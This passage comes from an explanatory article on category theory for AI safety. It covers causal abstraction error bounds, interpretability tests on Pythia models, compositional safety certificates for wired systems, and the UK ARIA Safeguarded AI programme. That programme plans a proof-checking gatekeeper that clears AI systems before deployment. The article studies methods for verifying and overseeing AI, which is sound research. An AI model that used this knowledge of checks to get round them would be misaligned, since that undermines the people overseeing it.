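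Rischel and Weichwald use the kernel to make modellers state how they would carry out each intervention. They expect a large error when one coarse intervention covers detailed ones with very different effects. But the kernel averages over these effects, so the differences can cancel out. In the case with zero error, every patient given a diet faces a risk of either 40% or 10%, never 34%. The original square would still fail, because it checks each detailed setting separately.

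### Errors along a chain

Modellers often simplify in stages, and checking each new model against the one before it is easier than going back to the most detailed one. Rischel and Weichwald prove that this is safe for their error. If f is an abstraction from M to M′ and g is an abstraction from M′ to M″, then

error(g∘f) ≤ error(f) + error(g).

The proof stacks two squares. Replacing the predictions of M″ with those of M′, translated through g, changes them by at most error(g). Then replacing M′ with M changes them by at most error(f), because processing two distributions in the same way can't make them easier to tell apart. By the triangle inequality, the total change is at most error(f) + error(g).

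Researchers had already proved that a chain of exact abstractions is exact. The difficulty was with approximate ones, as Rischel and Weichwald show using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. In their example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. M′ ignores the second air conditioner, and M″ ignores both. With both machines at their highest setting, the errors are:

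| Step | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|
| M to M′ | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| M′ to M″ | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| M to M″ | 1.52 | 0.37 |

These distances use natural logarithms; in bits they would be about 1.2 times as large. The two Kullback–Leibler divergences add up to only 0.61, but the overall change is large. M predicts a temperature above the lowest value in 39% of cases, while M″ does so in about 1% according to the paper's formulas (the paper prints 0.01%). Rischel and Weichwald also prove that two steps with arbitrarily small errors can produce an arbitrarily large overall error.

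In an earlier approach by Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, the modeller chooses a distance between outcomes and uses it to measure error. When abstractions are composed, the total error is guaranteed to be at most the sum of the individual errors only if the summary maps never stretch distances, since a map that doubles every distance also doubles any error already made. Rischel and Weichwald also object that the modeller has to decide how much differences in the coarse variables matter before knowing whether those variables are worth using.

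Their theorem is weaker for long chains. Five steps with an error of 0.2 each give a bound of 1, which any two distributions satisfy. The theorem also doesn't let us check a single abstraction one causal link at a time. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) gives a counterexample in which an abstraction has zero error from X to Y and from Y to Z, but not from X to Z.

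For example, let X be a light switch that is on half the time, Y a fair coin, and Z a lamp wired to the switch. A coarse model treats all three as unrelated, with the lamp on half the time. It correctly predicts that flipping the switch doesn't affect the coin and that turning over the coin doesn't affect the lamp, but it wrongly predicts that flipping the switch doesn't affect the lamp. Rischel and Weichwald's error measure detects this mistake because it covers every intervention and compares all the variables together.

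They also use a guessing game to relate the error to the real world. One player chooses an intervention and tosses a coin to decide whether to perform it in reality or sample the result from the model. The other sees the result and states a probability that it was real. With the right scoring rule, the second player's best average score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model and reality. If a detailed model is at distance 0.1 from reality and an abstraction of it has error 0.2, the coarse model is at most 0.3 from reality. This bound requires no new experiments, but it assumes that people carry out the coarse interventions as the kernel describes.

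### What the categorical version gains

Computer scientists and statisticians worked out the main ideas of causal abstraction without category theory. One of their definitions, constructive abstraction, gives each coarse variable a separate set of detailed variables and requires the square to commute for every intervention that fixes coarse variables. Other definitions allow fewer interventions or include counterfactual questions.

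Lorenz and Tull show that these definitions differ mainly in which queries they use in the square. They treat the coarse queries as arrows of a category. One functor maps each query to its answer in the coarse model, and another translates the query into the detailed model and maps it to its answer there. The summary maps τ then form a natural transformation between the two functors. Their framework also allows the detailed model to be a quantum circuit.

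This mostly improves the language, but it also led Lorenz and Tull to consider a stricter definition. Constructive abstraction compares how whole models respond to interventions. The stricter definition also requires each coarse mechanism to match the particular group of detailed mechanisms it replaces. Lorenz and Tull believe this definition is new and leave open how often real examples satisfy it.

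The distinction affects a slightly earlier attempt at unification, *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025), which also defines abstractions as natural transformations. Englberger and Dhami say that their definition matches constructive abstraction. Lorenz and Tull say that it needs a correction, and that the corrected definition matches the stricter version instead.

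Englberger and Dhami prove a result that modellers could use. They let modellers simplify a causal graph by merging variables, or by deleting a variable and connecting its causes directly to its effects. A variable can be deleted only if it is not a common cause of two others, so one could not delete the gene that affected both smoking and cancer in the earlier example. They prove that conclusions reached on the simplified graph with Pearl's rules for interventions also hold on the detailed graph, even when there are hidden common causes. Anand and colleagues had proved this for merging variables in 2023. The new proof uses Fritz and Klingler's categorical test for d-separation, so one categorical theorem helped to prove another.

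The chain theorem relies less on category theory. Its proof needs only the triangle inequality and the fact that processing can't make distributions easier to tell apart. But thinking of abstractions as arrows that compose makes it natural to ask whether their errors compose too.

### Testing an abstraction and finding one

The main objection to all this work is that the square can be used to test an abstraction but not to find one. Someone still has to propose the coarse variables and the summary maps. Ten detailed variables can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways, and each group can have many possible summaries.

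One response is to measure how far the square is from commuting and minimise that error. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) does this with Rischel's worst-case error. D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues write in *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) that earlier learning methods relied on information researchers often lack, such as complete causal models, known causal graphs or data from interventions.

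D'Acunto and colleagues don't need these, but they do need some prior knowledge of which detailed variables belong to which coarse ones. In neuroscience, for example, anatomy shows which lobe contains each brain region. They also require that translating the coarse model into the detailed one and then summarising the result recovers the coarse model exactly. Their algorithms search for a linear summary of the detailed data whose distribution matches that of the coarse data.

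The paper reports good results on synthetic and brain data, but doesn't test artificial neural networks. Its method also isn't guaranteed to find the true abstraction. In the paper's Gaussian case, reversing the sign of every coarse variable fits the data equally well, even though it swaps high and low activity. Since the data contain no interventions, a good fit doesn't show that the square commutes.

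### Neural networks

In *CT for Mechanistic Interpretability* (November 2025), Ardalan asked members of a category theory forum about a paper that uses causal abstraction as a foundation for interpretability. He thought there might be a connection to category theory, but it was not clear to him "what the categories are to begin with". One respondent pointed him to the papers by D'Acunto and colleagues and by Rischel and Weichwald.

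Englberger and Dhami had suggested an answer the month before. They treat a network as a deterministic causal model and define a category whose objects are causal models and whose arrows are abstractions. An algorithm that the network implements is an abstraction of the network, and so is a circuit, which is a smaller part of the network that performs the task on its own.

Englberger and Dhami also describe sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to re-express a network's activations as combinations of many separate features. A network can store three concepts as three directions in a two-dimensional space, but the three can't then be set independently because two numbers determine them all. In Englberger and Dhami's terms, training the autoencoder is a search for an abstraction in which each concept has its own variable. Their description restates the aim of existing methods precisely,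 but they report no experiments and offer no better way to train an autoencoder.

The most severe experimental tests of the idea come from work that doesn't use category theory. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) studies a method called distributed alignment search. A researcher proposes an algorithm with an internal variable, then trains an invertible map that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates, some of which stand for that variable. To test the map, the researcher runs the network on one input, copies the values of those coordinates into a run on another input, and lets that run finish. The researcher then makes the same swap in the algorithm. The score is the share of cases in which the two outputs match, so it measures how often the square commutes for settings that the network itself produces.

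Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs it. Their proof assumes, among other things, that each layer keeps all the information about the input and can produce every output. A sufficiently complex map can then extract the algorithm's internal variable from any layer, even if the network doesn't compute it there.

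In practice, the method can succeed even on networks that can't do the task. In one experiment, a small network was given two pairs of vectors and had to answer yes if the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither. A non-linear map scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

Another experiment used Pythia, a family of research language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Ann and Bob met at the park. Bob gave the ball to", where the answer is "Ann". The proposed algorithm's internal variable recorded the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100% on models with random weights, and could also align the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

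These results are also a reason not to rely on the categorical definitions alone. Lorenz and Tull's account of such alignments allows any invertible change of coordinates, linear or not, that keeps the model and its interventions well defined. Whether the square is a demanding test depends on which maps the researcher allows as arrows, and category theory does not determine that choice.

Restricting the search to linear maps helps. On the largest Pythia model, the linear score roughly followed the model's performance during training and came close to 100% only at the end. But the score was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify their intuition that the linear result is more trustworthy.

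Testing on unfamiliar cases also helps. A non-linear map trained on one set of names scored low when tested on another.

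## Can composable systems explain agents and their safety?

An agent and its environment are different systems that affect each other, so describing them takes different mathematics from abstraction, which relates two models of the same system. Categorical systems theory studies systems with inputs and outputs and how to connect them. It could help alignment researchers say when a physical system counts as an agent, and let engineers check a large system for safety one part at a time.

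### A thermostat and a room

An open system is one that other systems can affect. A simple example is the Moore machine, which has a set S of states, a set A of inputs, a set O of outputs and two functions. The view, v: S → O, gives the output for each state. The update, u: S × A → S, gives the next state from the current state and an input.

A room can be modelled as a system whose state is its temperature in whole degrees. Its output is that temperature, and its input is whether a heater is on. At each step the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. A thermostat's state is "on" or "off", which is also its output, and its input is a temperature. It switches on at 19 degrees or below, switches off at 21 or above, and otherwise stays as it is.

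We can wire them together in three steps:

1. Put the machines side by side. A joint state is now a pair such as (20, on), and so is a joint output. The joint input is a heater setting for the room and a temperature for the thermostat.
2. Send the thermostat's output to the room's input, and the room's output to the thermostat's input.
3. Decide what outsiders can see, which here is only the temperature.

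```
┌──▶[ thermostat ]───▶[ room ]───┬───▶ temperature
│                                │
└────────────────────────────────┘
```

The result is a machine with no inputs. Starting from (20, on), it goes through eight states and returns to the first:

(20, on) → (21, on) → (22, off) → (21, off) → (20, off) → (19, off) → (18, on) → (19, on) → (20, on)

The temperature goes one degree past each threshold because the heater responds to each reading one step late.

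The wiring consists of two functions, w and w♯. The function w turns the inner outputs into the outer output, so w(20, on) = 20. The function w♯ turns the inner outputs and any outer input into the inner inputs, so w♯(20, on) = (on, 20). A pair of functions with one going outward and one going inward in this way is a lens. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, treat the Moore machine as a lens too, because v carries information out from the state and u carries inputs back to it. Wiring is then composition of lenses. The composite has output w(v(s)) and update u(s, w♯(v(s), a)), and it can be part of a larger system. *Algebras of Open Dynamical Systems on the Operad of Wiring Diagrams* (2014) had already treated differential equations in a similar way.

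Categorical cybernetics extends this picture by adding wires for parameters that another system can set, such as a player's strategy or the weights of a neural network. During training, a layer of a network behaves like a lens because data passes forward through it and error signals pass back.

Double categorical systems theory adds maps between systems. A map sends the states of one machine to the states of another so that updating and then mapping gives the same result as mapping and then updating. This is another commuting square. Suppose a second thermostat works like the first but also counts how often it has switched. Forgetting the count is a map from the second thermostat to the first. A trajectory of a system is also a map, to that system from a clock that only counts its own ticks. A double category has two kinds of arrow, here wirings and maps, and squares that record when they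 are compatible. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (2025) uses this structure to organise systems, their interfaces and their interactions.

### When do states count as beliefs?

An agent and a room are both Moore machines, so nothing so far distinguishes them. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, ask when an observer can treat a machine's states as beliefs about the outside world. The observer chooses a set of hidden states the world might be in, and a model that gives the probabilities of the next hidden state and the next input. The observer also chooses an interpretation map ψ, which assigns each machine state m a probability distribution over the hidden states.

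These choices determine P_m(h, s), the probability, according to the belief at m, that the next input will be s and the world will then be in hidden state h. Adding this up over h gives P_m(s). When all the sets are finite, the interpretation is consistent if

P_m(h, s) = P_m(s) · ψ(h | m′)

whenever the machine can move from m to m′ on input s. If P_m(s) is positive, dividing by it gives Bayes' theorem, so the belief at m′ must be what someone with the belief at m should conclude after seeing s. If P_m(s) is zero, any new belief is allowed.

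For example, suppose a counter goes up by one for each "heads" and down by one for each "tails". An observer supposes that somebody is repeatedly tossing one of two coins. Coin A lands heads with probability 2/3 and coin B with probability 1/3. The observer interprets a count of n as odds of 2ⁿ to 1 in favour of coin A. At a count of 0, the two coins are equally likely, so the probability of coin A and heads together is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The overall probability of heads is 1/2, and heads moves the count to 1, where the belief in coin A is 2/3. The product of these two is also 1/3, so the equation holds. It also holds at every other count, since each head should double the odds and each tail should halve them.

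But another observer could consistently suppose that the coins land heads with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, and use odds of 3ⁿ to 1. A count of 2 then means 90% confidence in coin A, instead of the first observer's 80%. A third observer could suppose that both coins are fair, in which case every count means 50%. Trivial interpretations like this one exist for every machine.

Virgo and colleagues accept that a machine's dynamics cannot determine which interpretation is correct. They suggest its history might, for example if a designer intended one interpretation or evolution selected for it. This is a serious limitation for alignment, because researchers want to know what a trained system believes, and nobody designed its internal states to have a particular meaning.

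The definition does rule out some interpretations. Bayes' theorem gives only one new belief for each old belief and possible input, so all the states that the machine might move to from a given state on that input must have the same belief. If any input can lead a finite machine from any state to any other, then every state must have the same belief and only trivial interpretations remain, however unlikely most of the transitions are. For example, a machine that updated correctly almost every time, but had a one-in-a-billion chance of jumping to a random state, would have only trivial interpretations under this definition.

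Consistent beliefs can also be false. If we connect the counter to a switch that alternates between heads and tails, the counter's interpretations stay the same, because they depend only on the counter. This is sensible, since a reasoner can be wrong about the world, but it means that consistency is no evidence of knowledge.

Category theory mostly provides a language here. Virgo and colleagues write the consistency equation as a string diagram in a Markov category, so one equation covers finite and continuous systems. They also use diagrams to prove that a deterministic machine with a consistent interpretation draws the right conclusions from any sequence of possible inputs. The finite version needs only sums and products of probabilities.

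### Goals and good regulators

The counter has beliefs about a coin but doesn't act on them. Biehl and Virgo (2022) add goals in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which an agent acts on a hidden state it sees only through its sensors. The observer chooses a POMDP, including a reward for each combination of hidden state and action. The machine is an agent with this goal if its beliefs are consistent and in each of its states it outputs the action that maximises expected future reward, given its belief in that state. The reward is only part of the observer's interpretation, and the machine never receives it.

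Biehl and Virgo show that such machines exist by building one from a problem that Edward Sondik had solved. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability of one of two hidden states. The machine takes one action when this number is below 0.1188 and another otherwise.

Adding goals introduces another ambiguity. If the observer sets every reward to zero, all actions are equally good, so any machine acts optimally. For a non-trivial goal, however, the machine has to update its beliefs exactly and always act optimally. The observer also has to know the machine's internal dynamics, which Biehl and Virgo admit is a strong assumption. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) avoids that assumption by interpreting only a system's outward behaviour. The title refers to Daniel Dennett's idea of explaining a system by treating it as a rational agent.

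An older argument that some systems must have models of their environments comes from a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Its theorem covers only regulators that are not needlessly complex, so it does not show that every AI that controls its environment well contains a model of that environment. Control theorists have a related result, the internal model principle. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connects this principle to interpretation maps, but assumes that the controller can observe everything about the system it controls.

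Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, drop this assumption. They call an agent a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R of acceptable joint states of agent and environment that the pair never leaves once in it. They represent beliefs as sets instead of probabilities. When the agent is in a given state, its belief is the set of environment states that appear with that state in R.

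For the thermostat, suppose temperatures from 18 to 22 are acceptable. R then consists of the eight joint states in the cycle. The belief at "on" is that the room is at 18, 19, 20 or 21 degrees, and the belief at "off" is that it is at 19, 20, 21 or 22. If the thermostat is on and reads 20, the room is then at 21, which the belief at "on" allows. If it is on and reads 21, the room is then at 22 and the thermostat switches off, and the belief at "off" allows 22. A perfect reasoner would know the exact temperature after each reading. The definition allows beliefs to be less precise than this, as long as they don't exclude a temperature that is still possible.

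The theorem states that the pair never leaves R exactly when the beliefs defined from R update consistently in this sense. So every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model of its environment and a goal that it always believes it is meeting. The proof is short because it only restates one condition as the other.

This makes the theorem general enough to apply to a doorstop, which has one state and is interpreted as always believing that the door is somewhere in R. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and doubt that anyone should take it seriously. They contrast it with the interpretation of a detective whose beliefs change with each clue, but leave a precise account of the difference to future work. So the theorem doesn't show that a capable AI has a world model that researchers could learn from. An observer also has to choose the boundary between the agent and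 its environment before applying the theorem, as with Cartesian frames.

### Stable parts, unstable whole

The case for systems theory is stronger for safety than for explaining agents, because engineers can often say which states are dangerous without deciding what counts as an agent. But a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe.

Suppose two shops use automatic pricing programs, and let x and y be how far each shop's price is above normal. Each price drifts back to normal but also responds to the other:

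x′ = −x + ky
y′ = −y + kx

Here x′ and y′ are rates of change, and k is the strength of the response. If the other shop keeps its price at normal, each deviation shrinks to zero, so each program is stable alone for any k. To see what they do together, we can add and subtract the equations:

(x + y)′ = (−1 + k)(x + y)
(x − y)′ = (−1 − k)(x − y)

The multipliers, −1 + k and −1 − k, are the eigenvalues of the pair. If k is 0.5, both are negative and the deviations die out. If k is 2, the first is positive and their sum grows exponentially, so prices that both start 1 above normal are each about 20 above normal after three units of time. The pair is unstable whenever k exceeds 1.

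As with the power grid, no rule can compute whether the whole is stable from only the fact that each part is. Steady states do compose, as *The steady states of coupled dynamical systems compose according to matrix arithmetic* (2015) shows. In the pricing example, x is steady when x = ky and y is steady when y = kx. Unless k is 1 or −1, the only solution is x = y = 0. Zero is therefore the only steady state for both k = 0.5 and k = 2, so we can't tell from the steady states whether prices will return to normal.

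### Assumptions and guarantees

A remedy is to record more about each part. In assume-guarantee reasoning, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli formulated in the 1980s, each part has a set of safe states, an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. An engineer checks two things about the part:

- If its state is safe and its input meets the assumption, its next state is safe.
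- If its state is safe, its output meets the guarantee.

The engineer then checks that if every part's outputs meet its guarantee, and outside inputs meet any assumption made about them, the wiring gives every part inputs that meet its own assumption. If all the checks succeed and every part starts in a safe state, the whole system stays safe. This works even when the parts form a loop, because safe states at one step imply acceptable outputs and therefore acceptable inputs at that step, which imply safe states at the next step.

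For example, suppose a room's next temperature is the average of its current temperature and the temperature of the air from its heater. If both are between 18 and 22 degrees, the next temperature is too. Any heater guaranteed to blow air between 19 and 21 degrees is therefore safe for this room, and an engineer could replace one such heater with another without checking the room again.

However, the method can fail to prove that a safe system is safe. The thermostat from earlier keeps its room between 18 and 22 degrees forever, but proving this requires examining the thermostat and the room together. Separate conditions on each would have to allow 22 degrees and "on", because both occur in the cycle. They would then also allow the pair (22, on), which never occurs in the cycle and leads to 23 degrees. Once they allow 23, they must also allow (23, on), which leads to 24, and so on without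 limit.

Capucci and Myers noticed that an assume-guarantee check has the same form as a Moore machine. The sets of states, inputs and outputs become sets with conditions attached, and the view and update functions must preserve those conditions. The assume-guarantee method then follows from the composition of lenses. They also prove that if a detailed system maps to a coarse one with a safety certificate of this kind, the detailed system inherits the certificate. An engineer could therefore use abstraction to verify safety on a small model instead of a large one. But the map must commute with the dynamics exactly, and the maps that researchers fit to neural networks usually do so only for some inputs.

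Their general theorem gives both rules for any kind of system with a suitable notion of change and a suitable way of attaching conditions. It applies to deterministic machines, random machines and machines whose next state is only partly specified. Here category theory provides a theorem as well as a language, because someone studying a new kind of system can get the rules by supplying these two things instead of proving the rules again.

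### Lyapunov functions with slack

A system of differential equations rarely has a natural line between safe and unsafe states, so engineers use a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system is from equilibrium. The function is zero only at the equilibrium and decreases over time when there are no inputs, so engineers can use it to prove that the system is stable without solving the equations. *Dynamical Systems as Functorial Realisations of Abstract Evolution Shapes* (2026) argues that the nested regions the function defines around the equilibrium, which trajectories never leave once inside, matter more than its numerical values.

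For a system with inputs, Capucci and Myers look for a Lyapunov function φ and a bound α with

φ′ + φ ≤ α(input).

This means φ shrinks, apart from any increase the input causes. A system with such a bound is input-to-state stable, a concept introduced by the control theorist Eduardo Sontag. Small inputs cause only small lasting deviations, and the system settles when the inputs stop.

In the pricing example, we can use φ = x² for the first shop. Then

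φ′ + φ = 2x(−x + ky) + x² = 2kxy − x² ≤ k²y²,

where the last step holds because (x − ky)² is never negative. The same calculation for the second shop gives a bound of k²x². Let V = x² + y². Adding the two inequalities gives

V′ + V ≤ k²V.

The term k²V measures how strongly the parts' outputs can disturb one another. Rearranging gives V′ ≤ −(1 − k²)V, so V shrinks to zero if k is between −1 and 1. For k = 0.5, V decays exponentially at a rate of at least 0.75. For k = 2, the inequality becomes V′ ≤ 3V, which doesn't show whether the system is stable.

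Capucci and Myers prove that parts with certificates like these, joined by wiring that has its own certificate, always form a whole with a certificate. Slacks add up as systems are nested in larger ones. The whole's certificate proves stability only if the total slack is small enough and the whole's assumption depends only on its inputs. Two layers of wiring with slacks of 0.6V might each be acceptable alone, but their combined slack of 1.2V is too large. As an example, Capucci and Myers recover Sontag's result that connecting input-to-state stable systems in series gives another input-to-state stable system.

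This part of the paper doesn't follow from Capucci and Myers's general theorem. They had to construct the category of certificates for differential equations separately, partly because ordinary lenses can't record slack. So category theory contributed less in the case that matters most for physical systems.

Control engineers have also had a way to check feedback loops for decades. A part's gain is the most it can amplify its input. Engineers use small-gain theorems, by which a loop of stable parts is stable if the product of their gains is less than 1. Each shop has a gain of k (for positive k), so the loop is stable if k² is less than 1, which is the same condition we found using slack.

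The two conditions can differ if the shops respond with different strengths. Suppose the first shop has a gain of 2 and the second a gain of 0.25. The product is 0.5, so a small-gain theorem proves that the pair is stable. With V = x² + y², the slack would have to be 4V, which is too much. If we instead use x²/8 as the first shop's Lyapunov function, V becomes x²/8 + y² and the slack is only 0.5V. So the method of Capucci and Myers also gives the small-gain condition here, as long as someone chooses the right weights.

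It gives no better bound in either case. It adds a systematic way to combine certificates for any wiring diagram, including nested ones, using the same rules as for digital machines. This could be a useful design for verification software, but Capucci and Myers leave practical implementations to future work.

Both methods can also reject stable systems, because they use the size of a disturbance but not its direction. If the second shop lowers its price when the first raises its own, the second equation becomes y′ = −y − kx. The terms containing k then cancel, leaving V′ = −2V, so the pair is stable for every k. But the gains and the slack are the same as before, so neither method can prove stability once k reaches 1.

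### The distance to neural networks

We can easily describe a language model as a Moore machine. Its state is the text so far, its outputs are its replies, and its inputs are messages from users and results from tools. But this description alone doesn't make the model safer. To use assume-guarantee reasoning, we would have to define a set of safe texts and prove that no permitted input leads from a safe text to an unsafe one. We could list the thermostat's relevant states and use algebra for the pricing programs, but a large trained network has far too many states to list, and its equations have billions of learned coefficients. The assumptions about inputs are also hard to enforce, since anyone might write a message or web page that the model reads.

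Even a complete proof of this kind would show only that the system stays in safe states. It wouldn't show, for example, that the system eventually answers every request. Capucci and Myers hope to extend their framework to such requirements with supermartingale certificates, which verify random systems using a quantity whose expected value never increases.

The theories of agency are no closer to describing trained networks. Biehl and Virgo's definition requires exact belief updates, but a network trained by gradient descent would at best update its beliefs approximately. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor expect similar equations to exist for approximate reasoning, but they don't provide them. The good regulator theorem applies only to deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. Virgo and colleagues suggest it could provide a foundation for research on extracting world models from trained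 agents. However, the beliefs it attributes to a network come from R, so to calculate them a researcher must already know a set of acceptable joint states that the network and its environment will never leave, and therefore already have the safety proof.

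## What has the UK's Safeguarded AI programme bet on category theory?

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt to turn this mathematics into working safety tools. It began in mid-2024 and should end in late 2027. In the forum discussion *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View* (2026), John Baez said that most people working on category theory and AI safety were involved in this programme. He added that it was "not exactly about 'AI alignment'", because it aims to let people tell an AI exactly what they want and check that they got it.

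Several people involved in the programme had already taken part in "Finding the Right Abstractions", a three-week online summit that the Topos Institute held in May 2021. David Jaz Myers and Sophie Libkind, who now lead the programme's theory work, gave lectures there. Before the summit, David Dalrymple, later the programme's first director, recorded a conversation about where category theory might help with AI safety.

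Hirsh, a category theorist who acted as the summit's recorder, noticed that when a safety researcher raised a problem, someone, often a category theorist, would question the concepts in it. In one exchange he paraphrases, a safety researcher wants to control AI and is asked whether a thermostat controls a room's temperature or the temperature controls the thermostat. In most conversations he heard, the category theorists did not then offer tools for the original problem. He suggested a second summit to test whether any of the abstractions were suited to such problems. Safeguarded AI gave many category theorists a specific set of tools to build.

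### The gatekeeper

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan, which starts from the limits of testing. Evaluators can try only finitely many prompts. If they find dangerous behaviour, they know there is a problem, but if they find none, they learn little about the prompts they didn't try. Dalrymple wanted an upper bound on the probability of harm that holds for infinitely many possible starting conditions.

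His "gatekeeper" would provide this in four steps:

1. AI systems help human experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of which outcomes are acceptable.
2. An AI system trains a neural network for one task, such as balancing an electricity grid.
3. An AI system searches for a proof that the network meets the specification when it acts in the modelled world.
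4. A simple, trusted program checks the proof, and people deploy the network only if it passes.

Nobody has to trust the AI that finds the proof, because an invalid proof would fail the check. The specification can also refer to events in the world, not only the network's outputs. For example, it might limit the probability that someone suffers harm they would have avoided if the AI had done nothing.

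Dalrymple divided the work into tooling, machine learning and applications. He hoped to show by the end of the programme that a safeguarded system could outperform existing methods in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

### Why it needed a common language

A proof about a power grid may depend on events outside the grid. In Dalrymple's example, a lockdown changes the demand for electricity, and vaccine research changes the epidemic that led to the lockdown. Engineers might model the grid with differential equations while epidemiologists model infections as a random process. To prove anything about the two models combined, they need a language that gives both a precise meaning and a way to connect them. People also have to be able to read and audit what is written in it.

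Dalrymple wanted a "meta-ontology", a framework in which people can define modelling languages and combine them, because no fixed list of the kinds of things that exist could cover the complexity of the world. The framework had to allow for infinitely many states, random and non-random change, and both ordinary probability and Knightian uncertainty, which are hard to combine, as the example of the coin and the adversary showed.

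In *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, Baez (2025) says he thinks ARIA turned to category theory because it expects software based on general, abstract mathematics to be more flexible and easier to verify. Matteo Capucci, who works on the programme, replied that much of the category theorists' work was "putting together already existing things", such as model checking and compositional systems theory, and that the innovation was mostly in doing all of it at once. On this account, category theory is mainly useful for designing software.

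The theory strand, called TA1.1, funded 22 projects. Some had little to do with category theory, including one on faster calculations for verifying neural networks. Baez (2025), in *Category Theorists in AI*, describes several that did:

- Myers, Libkind and Owen Lynch proposed to use double categorical systems theory to build models of an AI system's environment that people can audit. When ARIA funded them, they moved from the Topos Institute in Berkeley to a new branch, Topos UK.
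- Sam Staton's group at Oxford, which includes Jack Liell-Cock, works on categorical and imprecise probability.
- Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs set out to design a programming language that can express functors and universal properties directly. They work at the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification (Glaive), a non-profit company that ARIA also supports.
- Capucci studies how to relate the different logics that people use to reason about complex systems.

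ARIA wanted these groups to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages. Dalrymple planned to judge the strand largely by how much its researchers built on each other's work. This is a sensible way to manage a theory project, but it doesn't measure whether anyone outside the project needs the theory.

### The pivot of November 2025

The machine-learning strand would have given £18 million to one non-profit to train models to use the tools. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, up to five teams received money to prepare full proposals. ARIA then cancelled the strand just before applications closed.

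Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He therefore thought that many of the abilities the programme needed would soon be developed without its help, and that the programme would probably have rejected every applicant anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, to tooling.

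The theory work also became narrower. In Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), Baez reported that Myers had been expected to integrate many teams' formalisms, but that all but a few teams were now separate from the main project and could do whatever they wanted. Three parts remained: a "categorical core" for programming with categorical concepts, the double operadic theory of systems, and some example applications. Baez was not part of the programme and warned that he might have made mistakes. In August 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* listed 15 of the 22 theory projects as active and seven, including Glaive's, as closed. The list didn't show which active projects contributed to the main one.

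ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for physical applications such as energy grids and made cybersecurity the first application. It had hoped to show a safer way to deploy powerful AI than giving everyone a general-purpose chatbot. But according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The new aim is to help society withstand dangerous AI. Dalrymple's leading idea in November 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

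By May 2026, Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, had become its director. Dalrymple stayed on as technical adviser.

### Codd's example

Ammann's new thesis in *Safeguarded AI* keeps the original bet. She writes that "categorical and diagrammatic foundations" make a common modelling language achievable. Her reason is that electronic circuits, string diagrams, the syntax trees of programs and Petri nets are all diagrams in the categorical sense, meaning collections of objects related by specific rules, so one framework can represent them all. A Petri net models a process as places that hold tokens and events that move them.

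This is a good reason to expect a common file format, but a weaker reason to expect useful proofs, because those also require the framework to preserve the properties that matter for safety. Capucci and Myers's theorem about combining safety certificates is the programme's clearest progress toward preserving them.

Ammann compares the programme's most ambitious goal to the relational database model. In 1970 Edgar Codd proposed describing data as tables whose meaning doesn't depend on how a machine stores them. The query language SQL and a large industry grew from this idea. Ammann wants a similar foundation for uncertain knowledge, with AI agents as its heaviest users. In the planned database, checking a new entry would be the same operation as checking a proof, so any theorem in it would be correct if the proof checker and its axioms were sound.

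Codd's idea succeeded because people built databases with it and found them easier to use. Commercial SQL products took most of a decade to appear, whereas Safeguarded AI will last about three and a half years. Ammann expects the most important applications to come after the programme ends. That may be realistic, but it means the comparison with Codd can't be tested by the end of 2027.

### What exists so far

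The programme has produced papers and early software. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* sets out the main framework, and Staton's group has a Haskell library for imprecise probability. Some of this mathematics came from other applications. Baez says his work on joining open systems, which his team uses to model epidemics, helped inspire the double operadic theory.

The theory team was also supposed to finish a "thesis" of about 300 pages explaining how everything fits together by September 2026. That month, ARIA's *Funded projects* still described the definition of the languages as an intended output.

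The most visible software is CatColab, a website for building models together. Patterson (2024) announced it in *CatColab* as a way for people to use modelling languages based on category theory without training in the subject. CatColab belongs to the Topos Institute, so ARIA is not solely responsible for it. But ARIA is the main funder of Topos UK, and Topos demonstrated CatColab at a programme meeting in August 2025.

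One example in Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) builds a food chain from two copies of a simple pattern. In the pattern, more prey leads to more predators, and more predators lead to fewer prey. The user makes rabbits the predator in one copy and the prey in the other:

```
         +               +
      ──────▶         ──────▶
Grass          Rabbit          Fox
      ◀──────         ◀──────
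         −               −
```

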